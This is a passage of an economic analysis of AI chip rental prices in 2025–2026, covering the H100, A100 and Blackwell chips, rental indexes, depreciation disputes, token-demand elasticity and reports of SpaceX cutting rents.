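The limit would be lower still for some work. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200, a Blackwell system that links 72 chips. When each user receives 117 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.12 on the H100 and $0.03 on the GB200. At 166 tokens a second, the H100's cost doubles to $0.24, while the GB200's stays at about $0.03.

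Those costs assume a large cloud company owns the chips, at $1.17 an hour for an H100 according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*. To match the GB200, the H100's hourly cost would have to fall to about $0.29 at the slower speed and $0.15 at the faster one, both below Zeoli's figure of $0.40 for the running cost. If cloud companies could buy all the GB200s they wanted, they would do better to switch their H100s off than to use them for this job.

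The limit also depends on what Nvidia charges. Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia could charge much more for its newest systems without losing customers. If it did, new chips would cost more to rent, and owners of old chips could charge more too.

### When chips are scarce

When buyers can't get enough new chips, some have to use old ones or go without. Suppose five customers each need the output of 1,000 H100s, and the most they would pay per H100-hour is $6, $4, $2.50, $1.20 and $0.60. The market has 1,000 H100s and 500 newer chips, each of which does the work of four H100s. Together, these chips can serve three customers. The rent per H100-hour has to be at least $1.20, or the fourth customer would outbid the third, and it can't exceed $2.50, or the third customer would drop out.

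Now suppose a better model doubles what each customer would pay. The table compares this with a market in which anyone can get more of the newer chips for $2 an hour, which works out to $0.50 an hour for the work of one H100.

| | H100 rent before the better model | H100 rent after it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | $1.20 to $2.50 | $2.40 to $5.00 |
| New chips are plentiful | $0.50 | $0.50 |

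Better models therefore raise the rent only in the first row. The newer chips gain there too, because each earns four times as much as an H100.

The market in 2026 looked much more like the first row. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that half the providers it asked had no group of 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and that customers had already booked all new capacity due before August or September. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips were turning to H100s. An H100 then cost about half as much to rent as a B200. This suggests that the last buyers to find chips had work on which a B200 was only about twice as productive as an H100. The gap was much larger in SemiAnalysis's test of fast responses.

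The rent in an individual contract can settle anywhere within a range. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) considers a customer renewing with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave would accept a low rent rather than leave a powered rack idle, and the customer won't pay more than it would spend to provide its own computing. Microsoft, which supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, also builds its own data centers, so it can bargain harder than a customer with no alternative.

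### Who keeps the gain

In the opening example, the user gets $30 of work from an hour of chip time that rents for $2.35. If several companies sell equally good models, they can undercut each other until the price barely covers the rent and other costs, which leaves users with nearly all the gain.

A company with a better model than its rivals can charge more. Suppose a rival's model produces $20 of work and sells for $2.50, which leaves the user $17.50 better off. A company whose model produces $30 of work can charge up to $12.50 before the user would prefer the rival. If the rival catches up, the company loses that premium, even though its model's work is worth as much as before.

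Estimates for Anthropic in early 2026 suggest that a model seller can keep most of the revenue it adds. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $44 billion, while its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70%. If those margins apply to all its revenue, the cost of running its models rose from about $5.6 billion to at most $13.2 billion. In that case, chip owners and other suppliers received at most 22% of the extra revenue, and part of that paid for additional chips rather than higher rents.

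Nishball and colleagues expect these margins to last. They argue that customers will keep paying for the best model, and that no company has enough chips to serve the whole market and undercut everyone else. The second reason depends on chips being scarce. If chips became plentiful, model sellers could expand and compete on price, and rents for old chips would also fall. Patel was more cautious in March, saying that competition prevents the companies' margins from growing without limit.

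Patel and his interviewer also discussed whether expensive chips favor the best models. Adding the same fixed cost to two products makes the better, more expensive one cheaper relative to the other, but in Patel's example the added cost differs between the models. An H100 makes either one million tokens of Anthropic's Opus or two million of its smaller model Sonnet. When the chip's rent rises from $2 to $3, the chip cost per million tokens rises from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet, so the chip cost of Opus is still twice that of Sonnet. The relative price of Opus falls only if it was already selling for more than twice the price of Sonnet.

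Open-weight models have many more sellers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, cites 18 to 22 providers for each of several popular models. The most expensive provider charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much as the cheapest for the same model. Competition had not yet pushed them all to one price, partly because they differ in speed and reliability.

### When cheaper tokens raise demand for chips

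If a software improvement lets each chip produce ten times as many tokens, the same work needs a tenth of the chips. Demand for chips can still rise if people use enough additional tokens. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If each chip produces g times as many tokens and the price per token falls by the same factor, a constant elasticity e means that people buy g^e times as many tokens, which takes g^(e − 1) times as much chip time.

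| Elasticity | Tokens bought after a tenfold price cut | Chip time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

The table applies when sellers pass the whole saving on to users. If they keep it as profit, users have no reason to buy more tokens, and demand for chips falls to a tenth of its previous level. Competition between model sellers can therefore help chip owners, even though it reduces the sellers' profits.

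The straight line on a logarithmic axis gives a useful starting point for guessing the elasticity. Suppose that a tenfold increase in tokens adds b points to a score and that each point is worth w dollars to a buyer. The buyer should keep adding tokens until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

spending per task = w × b / ln 10

where ln 10 is about 2.3. With 30 points per tenfold increase and $1 per point, the best spending is about $13 per task. The price of tokens does not appear in the formula. If tokens become ten times cheaper, this buyer uses ten times as many and still spends $13, which is an elasticity of exactly one.

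Real demand won't have an elasticity of exactly one. Once more tokens stop raising a model's score, buyers keep the savings from cheaper tokens, which pushes the elasticity below one. Cheaper tokens also make new tasks worth doing, which pushes it above one. Even if token prices don't change, a better model raises the best amount to spend per task if its curve is steeper (a larger b), but not if it only starts from a higher score.

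Anthropic's growth does not reveal the elasticity, because its models improved while the average price of a token fell. Customers may have bought more tokens because they were cheaper or because they were more useful.

Higher total demand also doesn't guarantee higher rents for old chips. If new chips made tokens cheaper, the additional demand helps an H100's owner only while there aren't enough of those new chips to meet it.

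### Ornn's study of old chips

Ornn's study combined published measurements of chip output with rents on September 1, 2026, to test whether old chips can compete on cost. Ornn sells data on compute prices, including a rental index and estimates of future prices, so it has a commercial interest in an active rental market.

It did this for two open-weight models. Llama-2-70B is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss is sparse and uses only 5.1 billion for each token. The "full use" columns are for a chip running constantly at its maximum rate, and the "base case" columns are closer to ordinary service. All costs are per million output tokens and cover only the chip's rent.

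| Chip | Sparse, full use | Sparse, base case | Dense, full use | Dense, base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 | $0.26 | $0.68 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 | $0.32 | $0.81 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 | $0.16 | $0.39 |

The A100 ran the sparse model more cheaply than every newer chip, at less than half the cost of the H100. It was also cheaper than the H100 at three-year and five-year contract prices. For the dense model, the B200 was the cheapest by a wide margin.

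The sparse result is uncertain because, as Ornn warns, the A100 and H100 measurements come from different outside groups with different software setups. Some of the gap may reflect better tuning. The dense figures for the A100 are estimates. SemiAnalysis tested the same sparse model, but not on the A100.

The A100's low cost per token also partly reflects its low rent. If it produced tokens for less than half the H100's cost, customers with suitable work should have bid its rent up to more than double. They had not done so, either because they had not noticed the bargain or because they saw drawbacks that Ornn's calculation leaves out.

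Between March and September 2026, the number of A100s rented and their spot price both rose, which usually means demand has grown. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, while providers listed 13% more of them. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100s, at spot prices 20% higher. Ornn's data cover only chips that providers offer on demand, and Ornn says it has not shown that open-weight models caused the increase.

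Ornn also estimated prices for long rentals. The first column below gives the hourly price of a five-year contract as a percentage of the hourly price of a one-month contract. The second gives the implied figure for the fourth and fifth years alone.

| Chip | Five-year price | Implied price in years four and five | Age of the chip design at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% | 11.3 years |
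| H100 | 60% | 47% | 9.4 years |
| H200 | 44% | 33% | 7.8 years |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 7.5 years |
| B300 | 54% | 43% | 6.5 years |

Ornn presents the A100's 80% as evidence that the market expects old chips to stay useful. But these figures are analysts' estimates, not offers that anyone can accept. The A100 had also already lost most of its value, so its price had less room to fall further. Zeoli reports that Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020 and that it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later. The same estimates imply that the H100's rent will roughly halve by the fourth year, which we would not expect if better models kept making the chip more valuable.

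### Which work suits old chips

Old chips are best suited to work that can wait. Ornn lists long-running agents, large batches of tests and RL training, where slow responses matter little if each token is cheap. 정 adds fine-tuning and the training of small and medium-sized models. Open-weight models help old chips find work because users can choose which chip to run them on, while a closed model runs only where its developer allows. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model often completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost. But closed models were cheaper at some levels of performance, and no open-weight model matched the best of them.

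Memory also limits the work a chip can do. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. A model with 120 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up about 60 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the user's text. A model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s just to hold the parameters. Agents with long histories need still more memory. The investor Tunguz attributed part of a widening price gap between the B200 and the H200 in April 2026 to the memory that GPT-5.5's longer context required, but the only evidence was that prices jumped around the time of model releases.

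An existing chip's value also depends on which number formats it supports. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can calculate directly with four-bit numbers. Nishball and colleagues found that this widened the newest system's lead over the H100 from about 17-fold to 32-fold. As developers design models around such formats, old chips may miss some of the software gains.

Electricity for an old chip costs only about $0.05 an hour by Zeoli's estimate, but power matters much more where a site has none to spare. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a GB300 up to 1,400, so a 17-fold advantage per chip is about 8.5-fold per watt. An owner without spare power might therefore replace H100s that are still profitable with better chips. But new chips may need different cooling and buildings, and the owner has to be able to buy them.

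Operators usually retire chips before they wear out. Zeoli reports that a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois replaced about 0.4% of its A100s and 0.8% of its H100s per year. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, but it counts interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. By then, Nvidia had stopped supporting the V100 in new versions of its software.

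### The dispute over chip lifetimes

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Most large buyers record the same expense each year, so a $1 billion purchase reduces annual profit by about $333 million if spread over three years and about $167 million if spread over six.

In November 2025, Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. "Understating depreciation by extending useful life of assets artificially boosts earnings," he wrote, in a post quoted by the AMR Times. He argued that companies should not assume longer lives for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

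*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the lifetimes from the companies' latest annual reports. These lifetimes cover servers and network equipment in general, because none of the companies reports AI chips separately.

| Company | Assumed life | Most recent change given | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some equipment | some cut from 6 to 5, 2025 | net income $1.0 billion lower |
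| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | most raised to 5.5, 2025 | net income $2.59 billion higher |
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | none | |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | none | |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | raised from 5 to 6, 2023 | expenses $20 million lower |

On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Microsoft had raised its assumed server life from four years to six in fiscal 2023, according to Hudson Labs. In July 2026, Microsoft decided to assume 25 years instead of 15 for its data centers and offices, but CFO Dive reports that this change does not apply to the chips inside them.

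According to Dubach in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia replied to Burry that older chips still earn meaningful revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them durable, productive assets that customers want to rent. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, also counts the rents paid for older chips as evidence against Burry.

These replies are strong arguments against a three-year chip life. A six-year-old A100 still rents for about three times its running cost, and CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 that keeps A100s in use until 2029. On a three-year depreciation schedule, the H100 from late 2023 would now have a book value of zero, but it could still earn about $12,000 a year.

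A company's accounts can be wrong even if its chips still work. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes between how long a chip lasts, how its owner spreads the cost over that time, and whether the purchase was a good investment. Under US rules, a company must write down equipment only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the book value. The H100 with a book value of $20,000 passes this test even if its rent falls to $1.60 and then $1.00, because it would still bring in about $23,000. At Patel's rents for a world of plentiful chips, it would bring in only about $7,400, and its owner would have to write it down. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable new chips could hide a loss on old ones.

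Zeoli accepts the six-year life but objects to charging the same depreciation every year. Under that method, the H100 from 2023 depreciates by $6,667 a year, which is 21% of the cash it earned in its first year and 56% of what it would earn in its sixth. A standard alternative charges $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth, which matches the decline in the chip's earnings much more closely.

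The difference would mostly cancel out in a company with equal numbers of old and new chips. When purchases grow quickly, most chips are young and profits look better than they will later. In Zeoli's model, equal annual charges amount to 31% of the cash generated by a fleet that grows 50% a year, and 40% for one that has stopped growing. So Burry may be wrong about how long chips last but right that current profits look too good. However, Zeoli's pattern of earnings comes from chips bought in 2023, when rents were unusually high. An H100 bought when rents were near their low point in late 2025 may not earn the most in its early years, and equal charges could fit its earnings quite well.

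## What chip rental prices show

If Patel is right, rents for old chips should hold steady or rise while new chips are scarce. This is hard to test because an H100 has no single rental price. In the same week of October 2026, it was $2.74 an hour by one measure and $3.53 by another.

### How rental indexes work

Both October figures appear in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower one is an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and gives more weight to high-volume rentals. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. Advertised rates tend to exceed what people pay, since customers bargain and look for cheaper providers.

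Prices also depend on how long the customer commits. An on-demand or spot rental can end at short notice, while a contract fixes the price for a term. SemiAnalysis says that most chips by value are rented on contracts, at privately negotiated prices. It surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers each month, reports the middle half of the prices they give, and checks these against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. It considers the one-year contract price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because large buyers turn to one-year contracts when they run out of capacity.

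On-demand prices can hide a shortage. Providers usually change their prices only when too many chips stand idle or none are left, so when demand jumps, the chips sell out before the price rises.

The composite described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is an hourly average that gives the largest cloud companies more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had left their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs. An index weighted toward the largest companies will therefore be slow to reflect such cuts.

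Longer commitments usually cost much less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares data centers' annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while recent three-year contracts at another provider, IREN, brought in over $20 million. Five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Some of that difference comes from when the companies signed and which chips they supplied. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some customers were paying more than the on-demand price for long contracts, to be sure of getting chips later.

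Combining prices from two indexes can create a false trend. The index that had the H100 at $2.74 in mid-October had risen 4.6% over the previous 30 days, from about $2.62 in mid-September. The H100 was at $3.28 on September 7 in Ornn's index, which tracks completed spot deals, so comparing that price with the October one would wrongly suggest a 16% fall.

### The H100's fall and recovery

SemiAnalysis has the longest history. In the table, the one-year price is the midpoint of its range.

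| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.80 | | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $2.85 to $3.15 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $2.50 to $3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | sold out | $2.80 |

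The H100's one-year rental price fell 43% between late 2023 and October 2025, as providers with plenty of chips competed to keep them in use. It then rose 38% in five months, although most of the industry had expected Blackwell to push it down much further. The rise brought the price to $2.35, about where it was in spring 2024 but still 23% below the first half of 2023.

The composite index hardly moved during that recovery, even as on-demand H100s sold out, so it did not reflect the shortage.

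Other sources also report that rents rose in early 2026, but by less. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the price-data company Silicon Data said on-demand neocloud rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15% to 20% since January, after falling throughout 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* gives a rise of 20% to 30% since October 2025, but the typical rents it quotes rose much more, from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000. The newer figures include the cost of rack space, and the older ones may not.

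### Summer and autumn 2026

The H100's spot price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to Ornn's index. 정 notes that it moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within those 30 days, so a single reading isn't very informative.

The B200's rental price rose far more. According to Tunguz, it was $2.31 on Ornn's index in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. The index showed $6.75 in early September, and the price peaked at about $9.95 on November 8, more than four times its March level.

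Silicon Data recorded a much smaller rise. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that between May and November, Silicon Data's spot price for the B200 rose 28%, its 12-month contract price 22% and its 24-month contract price 14%. If the two contracts cost the same per hour in May, the price of the second year rose only about 6%. Customers were paying much more than in May for chips they could use immediately, but only a little more for the same chips a year later. The B200's rent also rose faster than the H100's and A100's, so the shortage helped owners of older chips less than owners of new ones.

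### Contracts for old chips

A long contract is better evidence of a chip's future earnings than a spot price, because a customer has promised to pay. CoreWeave, for example, has a contract to rent out A100s until 2029. Its CEO, Mike Intrator, announced the contract in August and told investors that prices for older generations were at or above their levels from years before, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. He had previously said that when one H100 contract expired, CoreWeave immediately rented the chips out again at 95% of the original price.

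These examples come from a company that borrows against its chips and needs lenders to believe they will last. The report on the A100 contract gives neither the price nor the number of chips. Even a rent just above the running cost would keep A100s in use until 2029, but it would earn their owner very little.

In a comparison from October 2026, rents were 9% to 143% above a schedule of equal annual depreciation over six years. Such results depend heavily on the date. If the H100's one-year rent had started at $2.98 in October 2023 and fallen evenly to zero over six years, it would have been $1.98 in October 2025. The actual price that month was 14% lower, which supports Burry's argument. By March 2026 the rent would have fallen to $1.78, but the actual price was 32% higher, which counts against his argument.

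### The market softens

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had appeared within weeks. In December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of AI startups that had rented more servers than they could use.

The most specific evidence concerns SpaceX, which rents out chips from Elon Musk's AI data centers. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) carries an account by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe of a note that SemiAnalysis sent to clients on November 24. According to the note, SpaceX had cut its hourly rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 to $10–12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. Anthropic would also not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX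 was offering to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

Many outlets repeated the story, including 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), but they all relied on the same note, so they don't confirm it independently. The reports also disagree on whether Anthropic had decided to return the chips or only might return them.

In 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Musk disputed what the cuts meant, saying that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising, sometimes sharply, for large clusters built for training. He also said that the average rent SpaceX charged was rising and that Anthropic had told him it would probably want much more capacity. But Anthropic's executives had told analysts that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027.

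A cluster of 50,000 H200s is large by Musk's definition, yet SpaceX was offering it for 23% less than Ornn's spot price of $6.53. The discount seems to count against his claim, though large customers normally pay less than the spot price, and these chips would not be available for weeks or months. The discount may also reflect the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. If the returned H200s are in Colossus 1, they would be poorly suited to a large training run.

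The return is also small compared with the whole agreement. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips rent for about $180 million a month, while Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December. The $5 rate is still higher than Ornn's index price for the H200 in early September, which was $4.56.

Index readings from the same weeks are mixed. The Ornn figures below come from Cailianshe's account, and the others come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index. The B300 is a newer Blackwell chip than the B200.

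| Chip | Ornn, November 23 | Ornn, change from peak | Unnamed index, November 28 | Unnamed index, change in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.87 | −24% since mid-October | $10.85 | −5.7% |
| B200 | $9.07 | −8.8% since November 8 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| H200 | $6.53 | −16% since November 11 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| H100 | | | $2.95 | +2.1% |

The B300 fell on both measures. The B200 and H200 were below their peaks on one and rising again on the other. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that neocloud rents averaged 4.4% higher in November than in October for the A100, 6.7% higher for the H100 and 10.9% higher for the B200. This is compatible with a fall late in the month, because a price that climbs through October and peaks on November 8 can have a higher average in November even if it ends the month lower.

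In early December, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reported that spot rents were broadly stable on the SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn indexes. Ornn's B200 price was $8.92, slightly lower than on November 23 but 40% higher than three months earlier. At that rent, according to the article, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months.

The reports of surplus servers are still important because an index of completed rentals leaves out chips that nobody rents. Subletting is weaker evidence of a surplus, since SemiAnalysis saw renters dividing up and subletting their clusters in the spring, when chips were hardest to find. A renter may sublet because it has no use for the chips or because someone else will pay more for them, and the only way to distinguish the two is by the price and the time it takes to find a taker.

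Rents can also be high while servers sit unsold, because a server without a building and a power supply can't compete with an H100 that is already running. 中财网 describes a fear that manufacturers will deliver more chips than data centers can put into service.

### What cheaper tokens did to spending

From late August to late November, Ornn's B200 rent rose 48%, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. A company renting chips at spot prices would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep rent at the same share of revenue. If rent had taken 30 cents of each dollar of revenue in August and output per chip had not changed, it would have taken 86 cents in November. Long contracts protect the largest AI companies from most of this. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in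 token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that it makes lasting profits unlikely soon.

Figures for November give a rough idea of how much more people buy when tokens get cheaper. EconoTimes reports that between October and November, paid use of AI models rose 79%, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. The three numbers roughly agree, since 1.79 × 0.61 is 1.09 and rounding can account for the remaining point. If the lower price caused all the extra use, then

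elasticity = ln(1.79) / −ln(0.61) ≈ 1.2

The increase in chip time needed depends on why the price fell. If it fell only because each chip produced more tokens, chip time rose by just 8% or 9%, in line with spending. If it fell because sellers accepted lower profits while output per chip stayed the same, chip time rose by the full 79%.

A change in the mix of models could produce nearly the same numbers even if no model's price changed. Suppose an expensive model costs $1.90 per million tokens and a cheap one costs $0.10.

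| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model | 50 million tokens, $95 | 50 million tokens, $95 |
| Cheap model | 50 million tokens, $5 | 129 million tokens, $12.90 |
| Total | 100 million tokens, $100 | 179 million tokens, $107.90 |
| Average price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.60 |

In this example, use rises 79%, spending rises 8% and the average price falls 40% without any price cut. The elasticity of 1.2 would be meaningless, because customers weren't responding to a lower price. The November data contain slight evidence of such a shift to cheaper models. EconoTimes names two models whose use grew, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and developers generally give the name Flash to their cheaper models. The shift has been under way for some time. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that open models' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter,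 a service that connects customers to many models, grew from 27% to 75%.

Use might also have grown without any change in price, because models improved or more companies adopted agents, and one month of totals isn't enough to separate these causes from the price cut. If use would have risen 30% anyway, the price cut explains growth of only 38%, and the elasticity drops to about 0.65.

EconoTimes doesn't say who published the November figures. Silicon Data is a plausible source for the rental prices, since it has a separate neocloud index for the H100 and A100 and a daily index for the B200. It also sells data on token prices and use, and its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* blends the prices of leading and open-weight models. But this doesn't prove that the figures are Silicon Data's, and without a known publisher, it's unclear whose spending they cover.

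Estimates of spending growth vary widely depending on what they cover. EconoTimes reported that spending grew 40% in October. Ramp, which manages spending for tens of thousands of American businesses, found that their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic grew 1.65% that month, after growing 42% in July and a total of 1.5% over August and September. If a business switches to a Chinese open model, Ramp's figures no longer include its spending, but the others may.

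Eric Glyman, one of Ramp's chief executives, concluded that cheaper tokens no longer brought in enough extra use to make up for the lower price. He said this was because much of the work businesses give to AI doesn't need a smarter model. Phillips quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saying that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. But spending still grew slightly in those months, so extra use did just about make up for lower prices. Spending then picked up. In the week to November 15, businesses used 27% more tokens than a month earlier at prices 11% lower, which would imply an elasticity of about two. An estimate that changes this much in a few weeks probably doesn't measure a stable response to price.

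### What raised rents

Five explanations compete, and most of them predict higher rents at some point. They differ in what else should happen.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| More demand from agents | Rents rise with paid use and ease when use stalls |
| Too few new chips | Old chips gain from buyers who can't get new ones, and chips for later delivery cost less |
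| Dearer memory | New and used servers gain value even if use doesn't grow |
| Tighter credit | Indebted companies build less or cut rents to raise cash, while well-funded ones carry on |
| Export rules | Rents fall once, when the rules take effect, but rise for Chinese customers |

Rental prices in early 2026 are consistent with demand from agents. SemiAnalysis points to agents that run many steps at once, and to image and video generation, as sources of demand. Demand explains autumn prices less well, since Ornn's B200 rental price kept rising from late August while spending in Ramp's data had almost stopped growing. However, Ramp's customers are only part of the market, and AI companies also rent chips for training.

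Tunguz supports the demand explanation by observing that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the B200's price. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a new model appears every 41 days, according to Galaxy. If releases were evenly spaced, no date would be more than about three weeks from one, so a price jump at any time would seem to have a release nearby.

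A shortage of new chips explains why rental prices for old ones rose, since buyers who couldn't get new chips turned to H100s. It also explains why Silicon Data's two-year contract prices rose only half as much as spot prices, and why SpaceX would accept less for H200s in 2027, since buyers expected more supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

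The effects of demand and shortage on rent are hard to separate because a shortage exists only relative to demand. They should be easier to tell apart once supply catches up. If better models are enough to support the H100's rent, it should stay high as Rubin chips arrive. If the high rent also required a shortage, it should fall even as people use more tokens.

Higher memory prices raised chip rents by limiting supply. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading toward four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by even more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. When new chips cost more, owners of old chips can also charge more. The clearest sign comes from China, where TrendForce reports that an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February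 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. TrendForce's source attributes the increase to more expensive components, especially memory, though higher demand for AI could also raise the price of a used server.

Memory prices don't explain November's rise in neocloud rents so well. The spot price of one common memory chip rose 1.7% that month, while storage chip prices fell 15%, their third monthly decline in a row.

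Tighter credit came too late to have started the recovery. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that nearly all of CoreWeave's debt carried 7% interest, while buyers of its newer bonds wanted 15% to 16%. Eight extra percentage points of interest on a $40,000 chip add $3,200 in the first year, or about $0.52 per rented hour at the usage rate Zeoli assumes. Companies that must borrow at such rates will build less, which supports rents later, but a company short of cash may also have to accept whatever rent it can get now. A growing gap between what financially weak and strong companies charge would suggest that credit is affecting rents. SpaceX's price cuts don't fit that pattern especially well, because SemiAnalysis attributed them to short contracts and the new chips due in 2027.

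The export rules can explain at most part of the decline in rents. In November the US government stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, which leaves more of those chips for everyone else. 中财网 attributes a small, one-time dip in on-demand rents to this change. But Ornn's B300 price had been falling since mid-October, before the rules changed. The B300 was among the newest chips on the market, and its rent should fall first if supply is starting to catch up with demand.
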